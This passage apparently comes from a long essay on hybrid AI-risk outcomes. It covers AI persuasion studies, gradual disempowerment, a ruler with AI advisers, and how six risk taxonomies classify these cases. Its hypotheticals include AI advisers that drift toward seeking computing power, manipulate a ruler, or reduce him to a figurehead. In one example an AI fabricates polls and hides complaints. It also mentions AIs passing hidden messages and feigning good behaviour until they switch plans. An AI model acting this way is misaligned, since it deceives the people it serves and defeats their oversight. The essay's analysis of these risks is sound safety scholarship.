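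Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An adviser who talks to a ruler every morning can repeat an argument before its effect fades, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

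Their participants were also volunteers in online surveys, talking to strangers about policies they had no responsibility for. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. If the same holds for ministers, expertise would protect them somewhat, but not completely. The experiments don't show how persuasive an AI would be when competing with a ruler's trusted human friends, or with another AI arguing the opposite case.

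### From cadets to rulers

Horowitz and Kahn defend studying members of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in a real conflict. That is reasonable for aircraft, but not for a head of government deciding whether to sign a treaty. A head of government has staff, usually has more than ten seconds to decide, and may never learn whether the advice was right.

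The experiments give some reason to expect rulers to defer less, because people who were confident in their ability relied less on advice, and rulers are usually confident. But accountability to others seems to reduce automation bias, and a dictator lacks that accountability. He also faces complex and often urgent questions, and if his AI has been right for years, that should increase his reliance too. The net effect is unknown, and we can't infer it from the average results of students and survey volunteers.

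A study of senior decision-makers would have to measure how often they reverse the AI's advice and whether the reversals track its errors. The first figure alone can mislead. Suppose that two ministers each receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each minister reverses 20. (The figures are invented, and reversing a sound recommendation counts as a bad decision.)

| | First minister | Second minister |
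|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations reversed | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sound recommendations reversed | 4 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Bad decisions that remain | 8 | 36 |

Both ministers reverse 10% of the advice. The first catches most of the errors, while the second reverses good and bad advice at the same rate. The second would make fewer bad decisions, only 20, by approving everything. An outside observer might still take the second minister's reversals as proof of independence.

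The researchers would need to record what the minister intended to do before he saw the advice, as the aircraft experiments did, because an approval might mean only that he already agreed. They would also need people who could identify the AI's errors without relying on the AI. Even then, errors might be too rare to study. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a minister who considers 200 recommendations has only four errors to catch.

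A government could get more data by planting errors in an AI's advice during exercises, such as war games with real ministers and generals. Random errors would test whether officials can catch an incompetent adviser. To test whether they can catch a disloyal one, the errors should all favour the same goal, such as more computing power for the AI, and each should come with a plausible argument. Sometimes the AI should leave out a better option, because the aircraft experiments could not test whether people notice omissions.

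## What if neither the humans nor any AI is in charge?

Suppose the ruler's AI adviser is loyal and honest, and he checks its work carefully. It tells him that a neighbouring country has given half of its electricity to data centres and will soon be able to overrun his army and undersell his industries. He hates the thought of dark cities, and the AI has no desire for computing power, but he signs the decree diverting electricity to data centres because he would probably lose the country if he refused. The neighbour's president signed her decree for the same reason.

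In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could end up in this position. Steady improvements in AI could permanently end people's influence over economies, cultures and states, even if no AI seeks power and each one follows its instructions. Their case is mostly argument supported by historical examples. Their only model is a simplified simulation in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it.

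### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments give people a good deal of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions can't function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money from a job too. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, even under a dictator. Even harmful beliefs need living followers, so a creed that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear.

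AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people. A company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may decide faster than one that waits for its managers, and take its customers. As AI does more of the work, workers earn a smaller share of income, so their spending has less influence on what companies produce. Strikes stop working when employers can replace the strikers with AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, and one with automated police and soldiers needs fewer people to obey its orders.

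Rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources, are the closest existing example. Their governments need little tax from citizens, so they can ignore the public more easily, and they can use the income to keep the army and the wealthy loyal.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most of the jobs and the government supports the unemployed by taxing AI companies, people can still eat, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government polices AI-made media to protect the culture, it gains power over what voters believe. If voters get more direct power over the government, AI-made media could influence the government through them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising for more of it.

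In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost any realistic way to regain their influence. Dependence on AI isn't enough, since people often delegate decisions they can later take back.

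### What the people at the top would keep

Politicians in this future still pass laws, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could keep voting while high-level decisions "are disconnected from citizens and even politicians".

This resembles epistemic capture, except that a politician could escape capture by checking the advice, and here he might check it and find it correct. If every rival country has automated its army, automating his own may really be his best choice. Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even though everyone is free for a while to make uncompetitive choices. A chief executive can insist that humans approve every purchase, but if this is costly enough, she will eventually give up or lose the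 company's business to someone who never insisted. Over time, most people in office are those who made the competitive choice, whatever they would have preferred.

Wealth may not protect humans either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

These examples support only part of the argument. Citizens of rentier states have little influence, but the families that rule oil monarchies have plenty. The aristocrats lost power to other people. History therefore offers better evidence that ordinary people could lose their influence than that the elite would lose theirs as well.

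### Would the power go to somebody?

After the paper appeared online, some readers objected that the process would more likely end with power in the hands of a few humans or of plainly misaligned AIs. One of them agreed that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, but asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. This reader argued that if AIs don't tell their owners serious lies, AIs have no property rights, and no world war leaves people without a choice, then owners could see what their companies were doing and stop it. A politician could also win an election by pointing out that voters were starving while the state built golden statues of AI gods. The reader wanted a concrete story, plausible at each step, in which power ended up serving values that no human held.

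A co-author of the paper replied that the harm doesn't require lies, because companies already do a lot of damage by pursuing profit ruthlessly. Shareholders know little about what their companies do, and AIs could acquire decision-making power in practice without any legal rights. A chief executive who notices that her company is doing harm can stop it there, but her competitors will carry on. The co-author also conceded that the paper left unclear how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, and was interested in disempowerment partly because it might make a takeover more likely.

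The reader answered that shareholders get most of the profits today even though they know little about the business. This seems right but incomplete. People who don't understand how a company makes money can still decide how to spend their dividends, and would lose that power only if the dividends stopped or someone else took them.

A second reader argued that if developers could cheaply align each AI with one person, selfishness would be enough to keep some humans in power. As in the objection about savvy rulers, these people would ask their AIs whether a change threatened them and reject the changes that did. Another author replied that institutions such as companies and ministries develop and deploy most AI, so it would serve them rather than the people who lead them, whose interests differ. In this author's view, chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions in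 exchange for money and status. A prime minister who asked the government's AI how to escape this arrangement might get an accurate warning but no help, because the AI's overseers had forbidden it to destabilise the government.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a group loses by keeping humans in charge. A defender of the paper imagined two competing groups, one that lets its AI pursue power without restriction and one that insists its human members stay in charge, and predicted that the first would win. The second reader thought that caution might set the cautious group back only once.

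Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups start with equal resources and the unrestricted group's resources double every year. If the cautious group loses a fifth of its resources once in order to stay in charge, it keeps 44% of the total indefinitely. If staying in charge instead slows its growth from 100% to 80% a year, its share falls to about 11% after 20 years and 0.5% after 50. It would still be far richer than when it started, so it would be powerless only by comparison, unless the other group used its lead to take the rest. Nobody knows whether a one-time loss or slower growth is more realistic.

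The objection is strongest where one ruler or coalition has defeated all its rivals. The winner can keep an inefficient, human-run ministry because nobody is left to exploit the weakness. A future without anyone in charge therefore requires several powers that keep competing and can't agree to stop. That competition also gives each power a motive to end it by winning, which would be a human takeover if the winner's AIs were loyal.

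While a power grab is happening, it may be hard to distinguish from growing to avoid being outcompeted. A third author accepted that the paper should perhaps have covered human power grabs, but added that the more slowly things change, the less the two differ. Founding a company or a political party could count as either.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the opposition that new technology has often provoked. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička expects them to clash with a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI. He also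 expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI differently because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global outcome.

The early machine-breakers are weak evidence that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect an automated police force to predict unrest and stop it early. Differences between countries would help only if the cautious ones could survive competition with the others. Otherwise, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the strongest economies might be in the countries where people had lost the most influence.

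But even failed resistance would change who is in charge, because someone in the government has to give the order to suppress a revolt. If Jedlička is right that serious conflict is likely, there may be more identifiable winners than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and some of them may be very unpleasant.

### A ruler with several AI advisers

A decision within one government can also lack a controller. Suppose the ruler has three AI advisers, each loyal to the goal he gave it, and they rank the possible uses of the country's spare electricity as follows.

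| Adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury AI | Data centres | Factories | Homes |
| Defence AI | Factories | Homes | Data centres |
| Welfare AI | Homes | Data centres | Factories |

The ruler compares two options, follows the majority of his three advisers, and then compares the winner with the remaining option. The advisers prefer data centres to factories, factories to homes, and homes to data centres, each by two to one. The option he considers last therefore always wins. If he compares factories with homes first, factories win but then lose to data centres, and the cities go dark even though two of the three advisers would rather have given the electricity to homes.

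Who controls this decision depends on who sets the order. If the ruler understands the procedure, he can get any of the three results by choosing which option comes last, so he is in control. If the treasury AI schedules the meetings, it can put data centres last every time. But if the order depends on which ministry happens to finish its report last, the ruler and his advisers have produced a decision that none of them controlled. This differs from the bargain between a ruler and an AI, in which both parties knew the terms and accepted them.

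Rival advisers with goals of their own would try to influence the order, so an outsider could not attribute the decision without studying the procedure as well as their aims. The same problem arises when one AI takes instructions from several people. One of the paper's authors imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want domestic interests first, so it gets a muddled mixture that rival factions keep trying to edit. An observer trying to identify the AI's goals would find only the current state of the officials' dispute. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence.

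### Does anyone control the outcome?

Even before AI, nobody was in control of humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and their institutions. Nobody controls the world's bread supply, for example, and most people would not want anyone to. The system works tolerably well because bakers need customers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the danger is that institutions without a controller would also stop depending on people.

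For a single decree, one can again ask whether it would have been different if one party had wanted something else.

| Case | If the ruler had wanted something else | If an AI had wanted something else |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted adviser | Probably the same decree | A different decree |
| Figurehead | The same decree | A different decree |
| Changed ruler | A different decree | The same decree today, but perhaps not if the AI had been different from the start |
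| Bargain | Perhaps the same decree at a different price | A different decree |
| Competing countries | The same decree, from him or his replacement | The same decree, from this AI or its replacement |
| Three advisers, with the order left to chance | The same decree, unless he changed the procedure | Perhaps a different decree, whichever adviser it was |

Under strong enough competition, no single party's aims make a clear difference, unlike in the four original cases, where at least one party's do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by a single agent. With the three advisers, everyone's aims affect the result a little, but no one party's aims determine it.

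Competition can also make a succession a misleading test of who is in charge. An heir may keep the data centres running only because he faces the same rival neighbour as his predecessor, so an observer would also need to know whether the policy survived an independent replacement of the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of major corporate decisions and of the economy. These would show how much people had delegated but not whether they had lost influence, because an AI that did what its owners wanted would score just as high. More informative tests would be whether policies still changed when large numbers of people wanted them to, and whether a government that took a decision back from AI could bear the consequences of keeping it.

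Neither ruler in the competing countries controls whether the cities go dark, since each can refuse only by risking defeat. They might control it together if they could agree to limit their data centres and check each other's compliance. If they could do this and don't, they share responsibility for the result, even though neither could have prevented it alone. If such an agreement is no longer possible, nobody controls the outcome, even though the rulers still hold office and the AIs still follow orders.

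## How do AI risk taxonomies classify hybrid outcomes?

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for classifying AI risks. Six of the better-known ones are enough to show where hybrid outcomes are hard to classify. None of the six covers the cases of the ruler and his adviser, so placing them means applying each framework's definitions to facts it wasn't written for.

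Several of the definitions depend on what the AI's developer wanted, so the cases need more detail. Suppose a private company built the adviser, expected it to have a large and mostly good effect on the world, and forbade customers to use it in a coup. The coup was plainly misuse, so the event to classify is the decree that darkens the cities ten years later. The two competing countries, whose rulers have loyal AIs and sign because they fear each other, are a fifth case.

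### What each taxonomy is for

Shah and colleagues divide risks into four areas. They define misuse narrowly, as harm that a user orders against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". In a mistake, a short sequence of the AI's outputs causes harm that the AI did not foresee. Structural risks arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. The areas are meant to help choose defences, and Shah and colleagues describe them as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

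The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence for policymakers under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control, where AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and the report covers two: effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

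Bengio and colleagues point out that European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with that law, lists four such risks. Two of them, cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction, have little to do with the test cases. The other two are loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs of people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks from their models.

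Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled *The AI risk repository* (2024) to compare risks drawn from existing frameworks. Its causal taxonomy, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) summarises it, records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these three categories also has an "other" option for unclear cases. A second taxonomy sorts risks by subject into 24 subdomains. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its designers intended the subdomains not to overlap and to cover all risks together, a claim that does not extend to the causal categories.

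Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, make the strongest claim to completeness. They sort harms to whole societies with a decision tree about the AI's creators:

1. If no unified group is primarily accountable for the technology, the harm is diffusion of responsibility.
2. If there is such a group but it expected no major impact, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. If it expected a major impact but no substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected".
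4. If it foresaw the risk but did not intend harm, the harm is willful indifference.
5. If it intended harm, the harm is criminal or state weaponization, depending on whether the creators acted for a government.

Each case reaches exactly one endpoint if every question has a clear answer. Critch and Russell add that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be complete. They chose to sort by accountability because it helps show where new risks may appear and which policies could work.

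80,000 Hours has separate profiles on power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment, written to help people decide which problem to work on. The site acknowledges that some of the same dynamics could bring either misaligned AIs or the people controlling AIs to power. It counts power as extremely concentrated only if a small number of people can make all the important decisions about the future, so seizing even the most powerful government would not be enough. The ruler of a medium-sized country falls far short of this threshold, so the cases can be classified only by imagining that the countries involved have come to dominate the world.

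### Where the five cases fall

The table gives the most natural reading of each definition. Some entries are debatable, and the rest of the section explains why.

| Taxonomy | Drifted adviser | Figurehead | Changed ruler | Bargain | Competing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment and misuse | Misalignment and misuse | Structural risk |
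| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, but not yet loss of control | Loss of control | Risk to human autonomy, or manipulation | Malicious use, perhaps with loss of control | Systemic risk, but neither of the two covered |
| EU code's named risks | Harmful manipulation and loss of control | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control, in part | None |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, intentional; or human, unintentional | AI, intentional | Human, intentional; or AI, intentional | Human and AI, both intentional | Human, intentional |
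| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | Worse than expected | Worse than expected | Worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
| 80,000 Hours | Looks like power concentration, but may be power-seeking AI | Power-seeking AI | Power concentration, or power-seeking AI | Power concentration and power-seeking AI | Gradual disempowerment |

The figurehead is the easiest case to classify. Under every definition except those of Critch and Russell, whose categories depend on the creators, the AI is in control. The tests of control gave the same result. In most rows, the changed ruler and the bargain each fit two labels at once or could be given either of two.

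Critch and Russell's row barely distinguishes the cases. The company had the same expectations in the first four, so they fall on the same branch of the tree, whoever governs the country. Critch and Russell didn't build the tree to identify who governs, but two of the accompanying stories are close to hybrid outcomes. In one, neighbouring governments negotiate treaties with the help of mediation software that has learned to maximise its own use. It settles small disputes to officials' satisfaction, but makes the agreements between countries so complex that the governments can't conduct foreign affairs without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. In the other, fully automated companies trade mostly with one another, until even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

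In both stories, people keep their offices but lose effective control. Critch and Russell classify the mediator story as "worse than expected" because one well-meaning company made the mediator, and the automated companies story as "diffusion of responsibility" because many firms contributed. This difference matters to a regulator, who can give orders to one company but has to coordinate many, but it doesn't help a foreign minister who wants to know whether her decisions still have any effect.

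### Cases with two labels

The bargain gets two labels because both parties have bad intentions. This is not a problem for Shah and colleagues, because it only means that two sets of defences apply.

A case that fits two labels is hard to file under only one. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents reported in the news, uses the three causal questions without the "other" option. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight types, and each incident is assigned exactly one type, although it can have several subject labels. Someone adding the bargain to the dataset would have to record either the ruler or the AI as its cause. Allowing "other" would avoid this arbitrary choice, but the record would no longer show that a person and an AI had both acted deliberately.

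The changed ruler has two labels for a different reason. The way he came to hold his convictions resembles a hypothetical scenario that Shah and colleagues call paternalism. In this scenario, an AI helping to plan a new city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It persuades the planners, fabricates polls showing public support, and hides complaints, believing that people would agree with it if they knew better. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment and suggest that training may occasionally have rewarded the AI for changing people's minds.

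The same sort of training could have produced the changed ruler. The AI's influence on him in earlier years was misalignment. Acting on his new convictions, he now orders the AI to divert the electricity, which is misuse because the developer never wanted that harm. A single label for the whole history would omit either the misalignment or the misuse.

Bengio and colleagues come closest to describing the case of a single ruler whose AI has manipulated him without any person directing it to. They treat authenticity as part of autonomy, and define it as having values and motives that are "genuinely 'one's own'" and do not result from manipulation or deception. However, they classify risks to autonomy as systemic, meaning that they come from widespread use, and the evidence they review concerns groups such as clinicians and users of companion chatbots. They classify manipulation separately,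 under malicious use. The ruler's case fits only partly in each category, because its consequences are widespread but it involves one person's use of AI, and nobody directed the manipulation.

Two taxonomies can define loss of control in similar terms but include different cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in almost the same words as Bengio and colleagues, as AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The Consensus includes gradual changes in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bengio and colleagues call something similar passive loss of control, but they exclude it from their section on loss of control and discuss parts of it under human autonomy. They do include cases where people deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, perhaps because they think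 people should have less control. Since that section falls under malfunctions, an AI that someone set free on purpose is classified there even if it works as that person wished.

### Cases with no label

Suppose instead that the adviser's goals never drifted, but the head of the company that built it had secretly made it loyal to himself. It recommends the data centres because he wants them. If the developer's intent means the company head's intent, this case falls outside all four of Shah and colleagues' risk areas. It is not misalignment, because the AI is doing what the company head wants. It is not misuse, because the user is the ruler, who thinks he is making his country rich. It is not a mistake, because the AI knows what it is doing. It is not a structural risk, because one man could have prevented it.

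The gap arises because these taxonomies measure harm against what the developer intended. This works well for an AI company writing about its own precautions, since the company can assume that it does not intend harm. The risk areas were never presented as exhaustive, and a government that buys AI could close the gap by measuring harm against the law or its own instructions instead.

There is a smaller gap when nobody meant to change the ruler. Perhaps his daughter died, and in his grief he interpreted ordinary conversations about technology in a way that neither the AI nor anyone else could have predicted. Shah and colleagues define an AI's knowledge broadly enough to include biases left by training, so most influence of this kind would still count as misalignment. But they attribute harm to a mistake when it depends on circumstances the AI had no information about, as when it tells a joke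 to someone who is at a funeral. Ten years of conversation is too long to be a mistake in their sense. It fits the fuller of their two descriptions of structural risk, which refers to harms that nobody intends and that build up slowly enough for people to respond, but not the shorter one if a different adviser would have prevented the change.

Other cases have no label because they fall below a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count loss of control only when the AI is outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The ruler whose adviser has drifted can still refuse to sign, so his case doesn't qualify, although the AI is already getting the outcomes it favors. They have a good reason for the high threshold, which is to distinguish possible catastrophes from the many minor ways in which AI systems already misbehave. But a hybrid outcome could last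 for years without meeting it. The EU code's definition covers this ruler sooner, because he can no longer reliably direct the AI even if he could switch it off.

The case of the competing countries fits none of the code's four named risks, because their AIs are obedient and honest and nobody has used them in an attack. The code sets duties for companies that provide AI models, and it would be hard to say what a provider should have done differently if its model gave accurate advice.

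### Labels that change with the evidence

Some cases change category when investigators learn more about the AI's developer, even though the ruler has the same amount of control throughout. Under Critch and Russell's tree, the drifted adviser is at first "worse than expected." If a leaked memo shows that the company foresaw the drift and sold the AI anyway, the case becomes "willful indifference." If it turns out that the company built the AI to seize the country, the case becomes "criminal weaponization," or "state weaponization" if a foreign government's laboratory built it for that purpose.

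Power can also change hands without changing the classification. If the drifted adviser takes over the drones and the payroll and the ruler becomes a figurehead, no human is left who can veto the adviser's decisions, but the case is still classified as "worse than expected." That label is based on the creators' intentions, so it depends on evidence about blame rather than on who holds power.

Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for presuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. When several systems have different makers, there may be no shared intention, so Critch and Russell's own tree begins by asking whether the creators are unified. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that MIT's causal taxonomy is adapted from Yampolskiy's. The criticism partly applies to MIT's taxonomy too, because "intentional" is a poor description of a committee in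 which four members wanted the data centres and three agreed in order to keep their seats.

The drifted adviser's MIT classification also changes once someone discovers the AI's goal. Before then, an outside observer sees a ruler who signed a bad decree in the hope of making his country rich, so the cause is human and the harm is probably unintentional. Afterward, the cause is the AI and the harm is intentional. The third question, about timing, has no clear answer because the drift happened over several upgrades, and the company trained each new version before releasing it but while its predecessor was in service.

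Better evidence could settle some of these cases. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the AI itself, so in principle one could detect it by examining the model, whereas detecting misuse, mistakes and structural risks also requires examining how people use it. Investigators with access to the adviser might therefore find its real goal and correct the label. Until then, an accurate entry for many hybrid outcomes would give two labels with a probability for each, which none of the six taxonomies requires.

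### Sorting by the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, and many of these difficulties come from that habit. Both views tend to focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system behaved in an unintended way. The proposed remedies then focus on the same step, for example by restricting access or punishing the culprit.

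Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the problem with a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned it off. They were afraid that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

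The decree can also be traced back through several causes. The cases of the drifted adviser and the changed ruler look the same at the last step, where a man signs an order that harms his people. They differ earlier, because the first involves a false forecast about national wealth and the second involves years of conversation. Before that, the ruler may have bought the AI because his rivals had one, and relied on it because he had dismissed every minister who contradicted him. Each step suggests a different culprit and remedy, and there is no rule for where to stop.

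Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which involves asking how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI. They compared this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of what set it off. One of their examples is the First World War. On one interpretation, Europe's railway timetables helped to cause the war because they forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

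The competing countries fit this perspective very well because their case involves no malicious user or faulty AI. Anyone who classifies risks only as misuse or accidents would have to invent one or leave the case out.

Even so, it can be hard to decide whether a case is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe have in mind situations in which the risk would be much the same if one party behaved differently. Suppose that one of the rulers refuses to sign. If there is a 90% chance that his generals replace him with someone who signs, his refusal reduces the probability of the decree only from 100% to 90%, and the structure seems to be responsible. If the chance is 20%, his refusal probably saves the cities, and he is responsible if he signs. At 50% either description would do. (The figures are invented, and in a real country nobody would know them.)

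The structural category is little help in classifying the four original cases, because in each of them a change in at least one party's aims could have led to a different decree. It doesn't show which party matters, the ruler or the AI. The case of the ruler whose three loyal advisers produce a decision that nobody planned is also hard to classify. The result seems structural because no one intended it, but the ruler could have prevented it by choosing a different procedure.

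Shah and colleagues turned the structural perspective into a risk area that covers a wide range of harms, including companion chatbots that distract people from real relationships, the gradual loss of political and economic control to AI, and dictatorships that AI surveillance makes permanent. The last example fits poorly in a category of harms that no human intends, because dictators generally do intend to stay in power. Shah and colleagues say that structural risks often need solutions specific to each risk, many of them political, and they leave these risks outside the scope of their paper.

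Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure to complement the categories of accident and misuse, not to be a third category. They applied it to the Uber crash, which was also an accident. Used this way, structure can explain how any of the five cases arose, including why a ruler would give so much of his government to an AI. It can't distinguish between the cases, because it applies to all of them.

It would help to record the causes and the result separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this for the worst catastrophes, by distinguishing what starts them, such as misalignment, harmful use or competition, from endpoints such as extinction and permanent disempowerment. For hybrid outcomes, the record would also need to show who could still reverse the decision, and on what date, because the classification can change. For example, if one of the competing countries defeats the other, the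 pressure that made both rulers sign the decree is gone. The winner, or the winner's AI, then keeps the decree in force without that pressure, so "structural risk" is no longer the right label.

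## Should misuse and misalignment be kept apart?

Some writers think the categories of misuse and misalignment can't be fixed and should be dropped. Others reply that the two call for different precautions and could lead to very different futures. Both sides argue mostly from hypothetical cases, because researchers have hardly begun to measure whether a safeguard works equally well against a human and an AI.

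### Bob's business adviser

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) defined three terms by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators didn't. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but it happened through error. She then described a future that seems to fit all three.

Bob can buy an AI that plans business strategy, and whether he does will decide if his business thrives or struggles. The AI's actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and systems like it are slowly accumulating resources and influence. Bob suspects that if this goes on, they will control everything within several hundred years. Grace expects him to buy one anyway, just as companies use petrol vehicles even when their leaders believe climate change will be a catastrophe in a few centuries. Eventually the AIs put all the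 resources in the universe into thriving 21st-century businesses, which makes the future worthless.

The AIs' values win, so this looks like misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse to Grace. It may also have been an accident for the legislators and the AI's makers, who left the decision to Bob. She concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, and that an economy could easily destroy the future this way.

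Bob isn't quite a misuser by Grace's own definition, though, because he doesn't want a worthless future but accepts it in exchange for a good business. Her example still makes it hard to name one cause, since Bob could have had his business without ruining the future if the AIs had been aligned, and the AIs would have stayed powerless if everyone like him had refused to buy. Bob resembles the ruler who strikes a bargain with his AI, except that the ruler can punish the AI by ending the deal. Bob can't, because he will have been dead for centuries when the AIs collect their share.

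### Between accident and villainy

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) also focuses on people who accept a risk to everyone else for their own benefit. Krueger thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests a villain who got exactly what he planned. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and expects companies to deploy AI recklessly if they aren't regulated, which fits neither description. He objects to treating the two words as the only options more than to the words themselves, and he regards most of the existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change.

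The argument that followed was partly about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later first author of the Google DeepMind paper on risk areas, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody had done wrong, and Krueger called this a good point. "Misalignment" avoids the problem because it describes the AI's goals and leaves open who is to blame for them.

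Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between an AI doing what the people who turned it on wanted and an AI doing something they didn't want. He needs it to explain the risk to newcomers, who tend to assume he is talking about villains even when he repeatedly says he isn't. But he agreed that some catastrophes fit neither category. Two countries might each use an AI to try to win a war, and everyone might die in the crossfire even though both AIs did what their generals wanted. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say anyone had intended that result. The ruler with the drifted adviser raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because he intends the decree but not the poverty it causes.

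### Ngo's misaligned coalition

Ngo has a more practical reason for dropping the distinction. As AIs become agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to go off and do something by itself. From then on, it will behave much like an AI that decided to do the same thing unprompted, so the two dangers call for much of the same technical work. He gives several parallels:

| Against a misaligned AI | Against a person misusing AI |
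|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with the AI |
| Detect an AI that behaves well until it switches to a different plan | Detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the AI change its behaviour |
| Stop AIs from sending each other hidden messages that lead to bad behaviour | Stop people from writing prompts that do so, known as jailbreaks |
| Stop a rogue AI from gaining power | Stop a few people from concentrating power |

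Ngo thinks that, for governments, which actor is involved matters more than whether the problem is called misuse. He says that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. States will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it, so open models might mainly help people defend against states. Releasing models openly looks dangerous if terrorists are the ones most likely to make these weapons. The actor also matters for misalignment, since a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that major armed forces have deployed.

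Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. The humans may be in charge, or the AIs may be, or nobody may know which. He claims that outsiders usually don't need to know who is in charge, but they do need to know whether they are more worried about small coalitions, which benefit when AI is widely available, or large ones, which benefit when it is centralised.

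This is good advice for anyone trying to stop a coup. The chief executive who may be his AI's figurehead is equally dangerous to the government whether or not he is one, so the government should try to catch him either way. Davidson and colleagues recommend several measures that would help in both cases, including rules for the legitimate use of AI backed by technical guardrails, alignment audits, security against tampering, and stress tests of whole systems.

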